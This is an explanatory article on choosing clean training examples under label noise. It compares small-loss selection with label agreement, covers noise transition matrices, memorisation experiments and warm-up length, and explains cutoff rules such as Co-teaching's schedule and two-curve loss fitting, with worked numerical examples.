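# Selecting clean training examples by small loss or label agreement, and why one epoch is not enough

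## What label noise is and why networks fit clean labels first

Label noise means wrong labels in the data a classifier learns from. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. It learns from a training set, in which each example is an input with a recorded class, called its given label. The class the example should have is its true label. An example is clean if the two labels match and mislabelled if they differ. The dataset does not mark which examples are mislabelled.

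Wrong labels are common because careful labelling is expensive. Many large datasets take their labels from paid non-experts, or from the words around an image on a web page. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The highest figure is for Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures from shopping sites. Crowd workers can make slightly more errors than this, even on simple pictures. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) reports that 40.21% of the labels are wrong in the noisiest human-labelled version of CIFAR-10.

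One defence against label noise is to train only on the examples whose labels look right. The usual ways of picking these examples rely on the fact that neural networks tend to fit clean labels first and wrong ones later.

### How a label enters the training

A neural network for classification is a function with many adjustable weights. For each input, it produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the network's top prediction. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the given label.

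Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the network gives it scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Class | Score | Softmax probability | Loss if this is the given label |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| dog | 1 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| truck | 0 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

For the same network and photograph, the loss is 0.41 if the annotator wrote "cat" and 1.41 if the annotator wrote "dog". Training lowers the average loss in small steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. One pass over the whole training set is an epoch, and runs often last tens or hundreds of epochs. The only label the loss uses is the given one, so training pushes the network towards a wrong label exactly as it would towards a right one.

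### Kinds of wrong label

The standard description of label noise is a transition matrix T, in which the entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled as class j. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label, and each row sums to one.

In symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely. With a noise rate τ and c classes, the diagonal entries of the transition matrix are 1 − τ and all the others are τ/(c − 1). A cat image is mislabeled "truck" as often as "dog", roughly as if a careless worker had clicked at random. Some papers instead redraw the label from all the classes, including the true one, so "50% uniform noise" on ten classes makes only 45% of labels wrong.

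In pairwise noise, examples of each class can be mislabelled as only one other class. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses it to simulate fine-grained classification, where labellers confuse only very similar classes. The paper compares pairwise and symmetric noise with five classes. At 50% symmetric noise, an example keeps its true label with probability 0.5 and gets each of the four wrong labels with probability 0.125, so the true label leads each wrong one by 37.5 percentage points. At 45% pairwise noise, the true label has probability 0.55 and the single wrong label 0.45, so the lead is only 10 points, even though fewer labels are wrong.

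Structured noise confines the errors to classes that look alike. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) relabel some CIFAR-10 trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats. Images in the other classes keep their correct labels, so the noise rate differs from class to class.

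All of these models give every image of a cat the same chance of being mislabelled. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the particular example as well as its class, so the matrix becomes a function T(x) of the input x. For example, *LaplaceConfidence* (2023) notes that an unrecognisable image is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) suggests that annotators judge an object by its parts, so a part that they associate with the wrong class misleads them on every image that shows it. Instance-dependent noise is probably the most realistic of these models, but it is also the hardest to work with, because noisy data cannot determine T(x) without some further assumption.

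In open-set noise, by contrast, the true class is missing from the list of classes. For example, a web search for "dog" might return a fox when the dataset has no class for foxes. Choosing another label from the list can't correct such an example, so it has to be removed. Much of the literature doesn't address this case. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), for example, assume in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that the correct classes are known.

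### Two experiments on memorisation

The first of the two findings behind selection is that a network can fit random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in ordinary image datasets with a random one, then trained standard networks with unchanged settings. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, which is chance level for ten classes. With the original labels and the same settings, the network also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

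Networks can fit random labels even on a large dataset. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. It still fitted 91.18% with weight decay and dropout, two common methods against overfitting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) infers that such networks are not a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, although they generalise well on natural data. A network that has trained long enough has a loss near zero on nearly all examples, including mislabelled ones, so its loss can no longer be used to find label errors.

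In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks also memorise real data example by example. They trained a small network for one epoch 100 times, each time with a new random initialisation and data order, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network stored examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard. On real data, it classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples shrank to about what chance would produce.

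In a second experiment, they randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as the network fitted the noise. In later runs by Gui and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 50% uniform noise and no special treatment, test accuracy fell from 84.85% at the best epoch to 55.24% at the last.

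Held-out accuracy is only indirect evidence of how a network treats mislabelled training examples. Liu and colleagues examined those examples directly, in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled examples, even though it was being trained on the wrong labels. It switched to predicting the wrong labels only later.

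### Why the clean labels come first

Training changes the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. For cross-entropy, each example's contribution depends on its label only through the difference p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a one at the given label and zeros elsewhere. For the cat photograph above, the entry at the given label is 0.665 − 1 = −0.335 if that label is "cat", and 0.245 − 1 = −0.755 if it is "dog". So a single mislabelled example contributes more to the gradient than a single clean one, but the clean examples have more influence early in training because their contributions add up.

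Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) illustrate this in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* with a linear model and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share another feature that predicts the label. Averaging over the examples cuts the gradient for each example's own feature to a quarter, because the other three contribute nothing to it. All four contribute to the shared feature's gradient, so averaging doesn't shrink it and the feature's weight grows four times as fast.

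Their example contains no wrong labels, but we can add one by flipping the fourth label. The shared feature then gets three pushes in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, a net push of (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2, while the private feature of the flipped example gets a push of 1/4 in the wrong direction. After one step from zero weights, the model's output on the mislabelled example is proportional to 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, which is still on the side of the true label. If training continues until the model fits all four labels, the shared weight settles at 0.4 (it would reach 0.8 with clean labels) and the private weight at −1.4, which together reproduce the wrong label exactly. The model has then memorised the wrong label by using a feature peculiar to one example to override the feature that all four share.

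In a real network, the shared features are things like fur and ears, and random wrong labels on cats pull the network towards nine different classes. These pulls partly cancel, according to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), while those from correct labels reinforce each other. On ImageNet with half the labels randomised, Chatterjee and Zielinski found that gradients were more aligned among clean examples, which the network also learned much faster.

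They also replaced half of the ImageNet training images with random noise and updated the network with the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of their average. The median suppresses gradient directions that only a few examples support. Ordinary training fitted both the real images and the noise, but training with the median learned only the real images. The experiment corrupted images rather than labels, so the result applies to label noise only by analogy, but because it comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a correlation would be.

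The advantage of the clean examples does not last. Once the network gives most cats a 0.99 probability of being cats, a correctly labelled cat pulls with a strength of 0.01, while a cat labelled "dog" pulls with a strength of at least 0.99. Liu and colleagues prove that this reversal happens even in a linear classifier on two clusters of points with randomly corrupted labels, provided the clusters are tight enough and the data have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. The classifier first gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled points, but eventually memorises all the noisy labels.

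### When the order breaks down

This explanation assumes that the errors are scattered across classes. If annotators mislabel cats only as dogs, the wrong labels also form a pattern, and their effects on the network add up as those of correct labels do. At 45% pairwise noise, 55% of cats are still labelled correctly, so the network learns the correct label first. Above 50%, most cats are labelled as dogs, and the network learns that label first. On CIFAR-10 with pairwise noise of 50% and 60%, Gui and colleagues found that mislabelled examples could have lower losses than clean ones, consistent with their theorem on when small loss ranks labels correctly. The failure can also be partial. Song and colleagues note that under asymmetric noise, where some wrong classes are more likely than others, the losses of clean and mislabelled examples largely overlap.

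An overall noise rate can hide groups in which most labels are wrong. Under instance-dependent noise, for example, most cats may be labelled correctly while one recognisable kind of cat is almost always labelled "dog". These cats are mislabelled easy examples, and the network learns their wrong labels early because the labels are consistent within the group.

Selection can also mistake a clean example for a mislabelled one. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained networks on one ImageNet example at a time and found no significant difference in the number of steps needed between examples that are normally learned early and those normally learned late. An example seems to be easy because the dataset contains others like it. A correctly labelled photograph with few similar ones in the dataset therefore gets little help from the others and may be learned late, as a wrong label would be. Neither the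 loss nor the network's prediction shows that the label of such a clean hard example is right.

### Counting what a selection gets right

A selection rule can fail by keeping mislabelled examples or by discarding clean ones. Selection precision is the share of kept examples that are clean, and selection recall is the share of all clean examples that the rule keeps. The F-score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

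Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 examples are clean, and a rule keeps 6,000 examples, 5,700 of them clean. Its precision is 5,700/6,000 = 95%, its recall is 5,700/7,000 = 81.4%, and its F-score is 87.7%. A stricter rule that keeps 3,000 examples, 2,970 of them clean, has 99% precision but only 42.4% recall, for an F-score of 59.4%. Keeping every example gives 70% precision and 100% recall, for an F-score of 82.4%. Since the F-score can be this high without any filtering, it helps to look at precision and recall separately. Computing these figures requires the true labels, which is why many experiments start from a clean dataset and corrupt it on purpose.

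### Easy-sample mining

Easy-sample mining relies on the network fitting clean labels first. The network trains on all the examples for a while, then continues on those it already fits. An example counts as fitted if its given label has a low loss (small-loss selection) or matches the network's top prediction (the agreement criterion). *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) uses the agreement criterion to pick its "confident examples".

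Hard-example mining does the reverse and concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. This makes sense when the labels are reliable, because an example with a small loss has a small gradient and changes the network little. Liu and colleagues list slower learning as a drawback of selecting easy examples. But when the labels are unreliable, the errors are concentrated among the hard examples. Boosting, an older technique that gives more weight to whatever the current model misclassifies, has the same problem. It gives mislabelled examples such high weights that people have used the weights to find and remove them, as Song and colleagues describe.

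## Scoring a label by loss or by agreement

Small-loss selection and the agreement criterion both use the probabilities the network assigns to the classes at the end of some epoch. If p_k is the probability of class k for an input and y is the input's given label, the loss is −ln p_y, and the example passes the agreement criterion if p_y is the largest of the probabilities.

A higher p_y always means a lower loss, so sorting examples by loss is the same as sorting them by p_y in reverse. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) calls p_y the "self-confidence" of an example and treats a low value as a sign of a label error.

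The usual small-loss rule keeps an example if its loss is below a threshold λ. It goes back to self-paced learning, which gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and minimises the sum of w × (loss − λ). The best weight is 1 when the loss is below λ and 0 when it is above. Patel and Sastry (2021), in *Adaptive Sample Selection for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, point out that this remains true if each given label has its own λ. Someone still has to choose λ, and *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* describes that choice as a trade-off between precision and recall. The agreement criterion has no threshold, so the network's predictions alone determine how many examples it keeps.

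### How the two scores relate

A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees agreement. It means that p_y is above one half, so the probabilities of the other classes sum to less than one half and none of them can exceed p_y.

A label that agrees with the top prediction can have a loss as high as ln K, where K is the number of classes. This is because the K probabilities add up to one, so the largest must be at least 1/K. The maximum loss is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. If the loss is between ln 2 and ln K, we can't tell from the loss alone whether the label agrees. With two classes this range vanishes, so selecting by agreement is the same as small-loss selection with a threshold of ln 2, except for exact ties.

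Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the probabilities 0.48 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.07 for truck.

| Given label | Loss | Passes agreement | Loss below 0.7 | Loss below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.73 | yes | no | yes |
| dog | 0.80 | no | no | yes |
| truck | 2.66 | no | no | no |

The agreement criterion keeps the label "cat" for this photograph and discards "dog". Small-loss selection discards both labels with a threshold of 0.7 and keeps both with a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0.75 would make the two rules match on this photograph, but not on a whole dataset. On a harder photograph with probabilities of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28, the top label has a loss of 0.92, which is higher than the loss of "dog" on the first photograph. Any threshold high enough to keep that top label therefore also keeps "dog" on the first photograph.

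The loss depends only on p_y, the probability of the given label, while agreement depends only on whether another label has a higher probability. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines the two by dividing p_y by the highest probability, and uses this ratio to decide when to change a label. The ratio is 1 when the given label agrees with the prediction, and about 0.94 for "dog" in the table. The paper sets the cutoff slightly below 1, so a label can be kept if its probability is only slightly below the highest.

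### What an ideal network would output

Neither score uses the true label, so connecting a low loss with a correct label takes a further argument. Gui and colleagues give one for an ideal network, which minimises the average cross-entropy over the whole distribution of noisy data rather than over a finite training set. They assume that each input x has a single true class, f*(x), and that the chance of each wrong label depends only on that class, so one transition matrix T describes the noise. The proof has four steps.

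1. Fix an input x and let q_k be the probability that its given label is k. The network's average loss on x is −Σ q_k ln p_k. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the p_k sum to one, makes q_k/p_k the same for every class. Since the q_k also sum to one, the best output is p = q.
2. The input has one true class, and the noise depends on nothing else, so q is row f*(x) of the transition matrix. The ideal network therefore gives every cat the same output, whatever label the annotator wrote.
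3. The top prediction is the largest entry in that row. It is the true class for every input exactly when each diagonal entry T_ii is larger than all the others in its row.
4. Now take two examples with the same given label y, one of them clean and the other of true class j. Their losses are −ln T_yy and −ln T_jy. The clean example has the lower loss if T_yy is larger than T_jy, and this holds for every such pair if each diagonal entry is also the largest in its column.

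Gui and colleagues assume in their theorem that the diagonal dominates both the rows and the columns, but step 3 needs only the row condition and the comparison in step 4 needs only the column condition. So with an ideal network, the agreement criterion is perfect if the diagonal dominates the rows, and ranking by loss within a given label is perfect if the diagonal dominates the columns.

Loss can rank examples correctly within each given label even when the agreement criterion selects the wrong ones. Suppose annotators label 60% of cats as dogs but only 10% of dogs as cats. The ideal network predicts "dog" for every cat, so the agreement criterion discards all the correctly labelled cats and keeps all the cats labelled "dog". Within each given label, however, the correctly labelled images have the lower loss. Among images labelled "cat", the loss is 0.92 for cats and 2.30 for dogs. Among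 images labelled "dog", it is 0.11 for dogs and 0.51 for cats.

Small loss can also fail where agreement works, but this requires at least three classes. Suppose annotators label 55% of dogs correctly and call the rest cats, while they label 40% of cats correctly and split the rest evenly between "dog" and "truck". The ideal network predicts every cat and dog correctly, so agreement keeps only the correctly labelled ones. But among images labelled "cat", the dogs have a lower loss (0.80) than the cats (0.92), so selecting by small loss picks the mislabelled dogs first.

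### How much error the ranking can absorb

Real networks are not ideal, so Gui and colleagues consider a network whose probabilities are each within ε of the ideal ones. The clean example then has a probability of at least T_yy − ε for its given label, and the mislabelled example has at most T_jy + ε. The clean example is certain to have the lower loss if ε is less than (T_yy − T_jy)/2.

With ten classes and 40% noise, the uniform noise used here redraws 40% of the labels from all ten classes, so the diagonal entries are 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 and the others are 0.04, which gives a tolerance of 0.30. In pairwise noise, the nonzero entries are 0.6 and 0.4, and the tolerance is 0.10. The table also shows this calculation for 60% noise.

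| Noise | T_yy | Largest other entry in the column | Tolerance for ε | Ideal loss, clean | Ideal loss, mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 40% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.22 |
| Uniform, 60% | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 2.81 |
| Pairwise, 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Pairwise, 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | none | 0.92 | 0.51 |

(For pairwise noise, the last column gives the loss of the only kind of error that occurs.)

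So small-loss selection should work much better under uniform noise than under pairwise noise at the same rate. It should even work better at 60% uniform noise than at 40% pairwise noise. Under pairwise noise above 50%, it should select wrong labels more readily than correct ones. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels*, describe a related problem in practice. When a few classes supply most of the wrong labels, the network learns those mislabelled examples quickly.

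### Tests of the prediction

To see what happens when the condition fails, Gui and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with each type of noise at 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. They then plotted each example's loss, averaged over all the epochs, for clean and mislabelled examples. Under uniform noise, the losses formed two clear humps, and the clean examples were fairly well separated from the mislabelled ones at all four levels. Under pairwise noise, the humps were less distinct. Clean examples generally had lower losses at 30% and 40%, but the failures described earlier appeared at 50% and 60%, as the theory predicts. Because the losses are averages, the plots give little information about how reliable the loss is at any single epoch.

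Structured noise, in which trucks become automobiles and cats and dogs swap labels, gave more irregular results. At noise rates of 50% and above, some mislabelled examples again had lower losses than clean ones, which Gui and colleagues count as further support. I think this evidence is weaker than the result for pairwise noise.

At 60% structured noise, the column condition fails only for cats and dogs. It still holds for trucks and automobiles, because no automobiles are labelled "truck". An ideal network would give a truck labelled "automobile" a loss of 0.51 and a correctly labelled truck a loss of 0.92, but the two have different given labels, so the theorem does not apply to this comparison. Some of the overlap may therefore come from plotting all the labels together.

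Precision, the share of selected examples whose labels are clean, tests the selection more directly. Gui and colleagues ran Co-teaching, a method in which two networks pick small-loss examples for each other, and had it keep a share of examples equal to one minus the noise rate. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its precision at 40% noise was 92.34% under uniform noise but 65.21% under pairwise noise. About 60% of the labels are clean in both cases, so under pairwise noise the selection was only about five points better than picking examples at random. On CIFAR-10, precision was higher at 70% uniform noise (85.32%) than at 40% pairwise noise (81.36%). The tolerance is also higher in the uniform case, at 0.15 compared with 0.10.

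They also trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the noisy training set. With more data, the gap between the losses of clean and mislabelled examples widened and precision rose. This fits the tolerance bound if more data brings a network closer to the ideal one. That is plausible, but they did not measure the distance.

### Networks far from the ideal

At 40% uniform noise, the network's error exceeds the tolerance of 0.30 at both the start and the end of a long training run. An untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, while the ideal network gives a clean example's label 0.64, so the error is 0.54. A network that has memorised its labels gives "dog" a probability near 1 on a cat labelled "dog", while the ideal is 0.04, so the error is about 0.96. The theorem can apply only between these two stages, and it doesn't specify when. Gui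 and colleagues accept that after a warm-up the error is usually within the tolerance for only some of the examples, which justifies picking a small clean subset but not sorting the whole dataset.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses how a two-layer network trains, rather than assuming an ideal network. The data has two classes, and each input has one patch that reveals the class and another that is random noise. Labels flip at random with a probability below one half. At the end of a first stage, every clean example has a loss of at most ln 2 and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least ln 2. With two classes, both loss and label agreement therefore separate the examples perfectly. Later, the network uses the random patches to fit a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples.

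The proof requires inputs with very many dimensions, and it doesn't show how to compute when the first stage ends on real data. The paper suggests using the peak in validation accuracy as a guide. The same two stages also appeared in a deeper network trained on CIFAR-10's airplane and automobile images with 20% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the wrong labels fell, then rose to 100%.

A network that has memorised its training labels agrees with all of them, so agreement cannot separate the correct labels from the wrong ones. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) therefore train on one half of the data and apply the agreement criterion to the other half. They argue that a large network that has fitted its noisy labels reproduces the noise on new examples, predicting class j for an input of class i with probability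 T_ij, the same probability with which the noise gives that input label j. The prediction and the given label of a held-out example are independent, so they match with probability Σ_j T_ij² and are both correct with probability T_ii². For class i, the precision is therefore T_ii² / Σ_j T_ij², and the recall is T_ii.

For ten classes and 40% noise, precision is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16/9) = 95% if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% if they all go to one class. Recall is 60% in both cases. An ideal network would have 100% precision and recall under either type of noise, because it always predicts the most probable label, whereas the memorising network in effect draws a label at random from the row. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network came close to these formulas. A 32-layer network trained for only 50 epochs did better than the formulas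 predict, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less overfitting.

### Ambiguous inputs and errors that depend on the example

Zheng and colleagues drop the assumption that every input has one certain true class, and count a label as correct if it is the most probable class for its input. For two classes, they prove that if the network's probabilities are close to those of the noisy labels, the network rarely gives a correct label a probability below (1 − |a − b|)/2, where a and b are the two flip rates. When the flip rates are equal, the cutoff is one half, which is the agreement criterion. If the rates are 10% and 40%, the cutoff drops to 0.35, so a label can be correct even when the network gives the other class a higher probability. In their test on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, almost no labels were both correct and below the cutoff.

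Noise that depends on the example is a more serious problem, and Gui and colleagues leave it to future work. It breaks step 2 of their proof because two cats can have different chances of each label. In the earlier example, annotators usually label a recognisable kind of cat "dog". Suppose they do so 70% of the time. The ideal network gives these cats a probability of 0.7 for "dog", so the wrong label has a loss of 0.36 and the right one has a loss of 1.20. The agreement criterion keeps the wrong labels and discards the right ones.

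A better network would not help, because this one already matches the noisy data perfectly. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit. If there are K classes and the noisy labels carry little or no information about the best class on a share s of the inputs, any method that learns only from noisy labels has, in the worst case, an excess error of at least s(K − 1)/K. With ten classes and s = 10%, that is nine percentage points.

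### Comparing examples with different labels

Gui and colleagues' theorem only covers comparisons between examples with the same given label. Under 40% structured noise, an ideal network would have a loss of 0 on a correctly labelled frog and 0.51 on a correctly labelled truck, because annotators never mislabel frogs. A single ranking of all the examples would therefore favour frogs over trucks even when both are labelled correctly. Patel and Sastry add that the losses a real network can reach on clean examples differ between classes and change during training. When Gui and colleagues ranked examples within each given label, precision under 40% structured noise rose from 91.98% to 94.96%. Under 40% pairwise noise, where every class has the same noise rate, it rose only from 84.60% to 84.68%.

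The agreement criterion compares classes within one example, so it has a different weakness. Northcutt and colleagues warn that it fails when the network is overconfident about some classes, or when some classes are much more common than others. In the extreme case, a network inflates the probability of "dog" so much that "dog" is its top prediction for every image, and the criterion keeps only the examples labelled "dog". Ranking examples within each given label can avoid this problem, because inflating the probability of "dog" by the same factor for every image doesn't change the order of the examples labelled "dog".

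Northcutt and colleagues also compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, using predictions on held-out examples. One version removed every example that failed the agreement criterion, and another removed the examples with the lowest p_y within each given label. When the errors were spread over all pairs of classes, a network retrained on the remaining data reached a test accuracy of 83.9% with agreement and 84.8% with the ranking. When the errors were concentrated in fewer pairs, the figures were 84.2% and 86.2%. Training on all the data gave 60.2% and 57.3% in the two cases, so the choice of score mattered far less than whether suspect labels were removed. Part of the small difference between the scores may also come from the number of examples removed, which was set for each label by an estimate of the noise in the ranking version and by the criterion itself in the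 agreement version.

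## Deciding how many examples to keep and what to do with the rest

A score puts the labels in order, but someone still has to decide where to cut. A selection run usually has five steps:

1. Warm up: train the network on all the examples for a few epochs.
2. Score every given label by its loss or by agreement.
3. Keep the examples that pass some cutoff.
4. Train on the kept examples.
5. Go back to step 2 with the updated network.

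Methods differ in how often they select examples. Co-teaching selects them afresh in every small batch. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) scores the whole dataset before each epoch. *SELF* (Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues, 2019) trains until accuracy on held-out data stops improving, then filters the labels and trains again. Gui and colleagues select only once, after training on all the data for 200 epochs. When selection is repeated, a rejected example can return. *SELF* always filters the original set of labels, so a clean but hard example rejected in one round can be kept in a later one.

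### How long to warm up

If the warm-up is too short, the network still gives every class about the same probability, so ranking examples by score is mostly chance. Keeping 60% of the examples at that point discards about 40% of the clean ones and leaves the share of wrong labels almost unchanged. A network that warms up for too long memorises many wrong labels, so their losses are low too.

The right warm-up length depends on the data and the network. Li and colleagues warm up for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, but for only one on Clothing1M, where they start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Their Clothing1M epoch is only 1,000 batches of 32 images, so epochs are a poor unit for comparing datasets. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) fine-tunes a pretrained network on medical images with a five-epoch warm-up and reports that the exact length made little difference,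 though that may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

Even ten epochs can be too many when the label errors follow a pattern. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, Li and colleagues found that after ten epochs the network was so confident that most losses were close to zero and could no longer be used to separate clean from mislabelled examples. They therefore subtract the entropy of the prediction from the loss during warm-up. Entropy is −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. For probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, with the first class as the given label, the loss is 0.41 and the entropy is 0.83, so the total is −0.42. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, the total is higher, at −0.05. Since training minimises this total, it favours the less confident prediction, and the losses stay spread out for longer.

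Held-out accuracy can show when to stop even if the held-out labels are noisy, but it becomes unreliable at high noise. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues reached 69.91% test accuracy when they used noisy held-out labels to decide when to stop each round, and 79.93% with 1,000 clean ones.

### A fixed share with a gradual schedule

The simplest cutoff keeps a share of examples equal to one minus the noise rate. Co-teaching approaches this share gradually, which takes the place of a separate warm-up. In epoch T, it keeps the share

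R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1)

of each batch, where τ is the noise rate and T_k is the epoch at which the schedule levels off. Han and colleagues use T_k = 10 and batches of 128. At 40% noise, the schedule runs as follows.

| Epoch T | Keep rate R(T) | 128 × R(T) | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 122.88 | 123 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 102.40 | 103 |
| 10 and later | 0.60 | 76.80 | 77 |

The values in the last column are rounded up because the algorithm requires at least this share. The rate starts high because the network has not yet memorised anything, and it falls before memorisation begins.

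The rule assumes that the noise rate is known and is the same in every batch. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, object to the second assumption. If batches are random draws, a batch of 128 at 40% noise has 76.8 clean examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. When a batch has only 66 clean examples, the rule still keeps 77, so at least 11 of the kept labels are wrong. Averaged over batches, about 3% of the kept labels would be wrong even if the ranking were perfect. Ranking the whole dataset at once avoids these errors, but it takes an extra pass over the data.

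A wrong noise rate does more damage. If the estimate is too low, the rule keeps more examples than there are clean ones. Patel and Sastry tested three methods that need a noise rate, including Co-teaching, by setting it to 50% when the true rate was 70%. The methods keep half the data although only 30% of it is clean, so their precision cannot exceed 30/50 = 60%, however good the ranking. Test accuracy fell on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

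If the estimated noise rate is too high, the rule discards clean examples, which is often less harmful than keeping mislabeled ones. Han and colleagues held the true noise rate fixed on MNIST, varied τ, and measured Co-teaching's test accuracy.

| True noise | τ at 0.5 × true rate | 0.75 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 45% | 66.74% | 77.86% | 87.63% | 97.89% | 69.47% |
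| Symmetric, 50% | 75.89% | 82.00% | 91.32% | 98.62% | 79.43% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 94.94% | 96.25% | 97.25% | 98.90% | 99.39% |

In every row, a setting other than the true noise rate gave the best result. At 50% noise, accuracy rose by seven points when the method kept 37.5% of the examples instead of 50%, then fell sharply when it kept only 25%. MNIST digits are easy and repetitive, so dropping extra examples probably does less harm than it would on a harder dataset. The shape of the schedule mattered much less. Under 45% pairwise noise, eight of nine schedules gave accuracies between 87.29% and 88.43%, although some reached the final rate within four epochs and one had not reached it after 200. The ninth gave 75.56%.

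To estimate the noise rate, Gui and colleagues suggest checking a small random sample by hand. If 80 of 200 labels are wrong, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points. A published noise parameter can differ from the actual noise rate. In structured noise with a parameter of 40%, only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes receive errors, so 20% of all labels are wrong. Patel and Sastry note that methods given the 40% figure kept 60% of the data when about 80% was clean, so they could recover at most 75% of the clean examples.

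### Fitting two curves to the losses

Li and colleagues estimate the cutoff from the losses, so they don't need a noise rate. They assume the losses come from two overlapping bell curves and use the standard expectation–maximization algorithm to find each curve's mean, spread and share of the examples. They treat the curve with the lower mean as the clean one and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each example's loss came from it.

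Suppose the losses, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fit a clean curve with mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.10 and a 60% share, and a mislabelled curve with mean 0.60, standard deviation 0.20 and a 40% share. At a loss of 0.30, the clean curve has a height of 0.540 and the other a height of 0.648. The probability that the example is clean is therefore

(0.6 × 0.540) / (0.6 × 0.540 + 0.4 × 0.648) = 0.324 / 0.583 = 0.56.

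Li and colleagues usually keep an example if this probability is at least 0.5, so they would keep this one. At 90% noise they raise the threshold to 0.6 and would reject it. If its loss were slightly higher, at 0.35, the probability would be only 0.22.

The fit doesn't require a known noise rate, but it assumes that the losses form two groups and that the lower group is clean. The overconfident network described earlier violates the first assumption, and pairwise noise above 50% violates the second. The algorithm gives no warning in either case, because it always returns two curves. The type of curve also matters. Li and colleagues found that beta distributions, an earlier choice, tended to come out flat and failed under asymmetric noise. Moturu and colleagues, who fit curves to a different score, found that with two curves their method changed many correct labels on borderline images. They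 added a third curve for a middle group, whose labels the method leaves unchanged.

### A threshold from each batch

Patel and Sastry compute a new threshold for every given label in every batch. For examples labelled "cat", for instance, they find the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities the network gives to "cat" and keep the examples whose probability is at least the mean plus one standard deviation. If five such images have probabilities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05, the mean is 0.48, the standard deviation is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.78, so only the first image is kept.

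This rule doesn't require the noise rate and adds little computation. A CIFAR-10 run took 931 seconds, compared with 826 for ordinary training and 1,688 for Co-teaching. On Clothing1M, the rule reached 72.28% accuracy, compared with 68.8% without selection. DivideMix reached 74.76% but took about 2.4 times as long.

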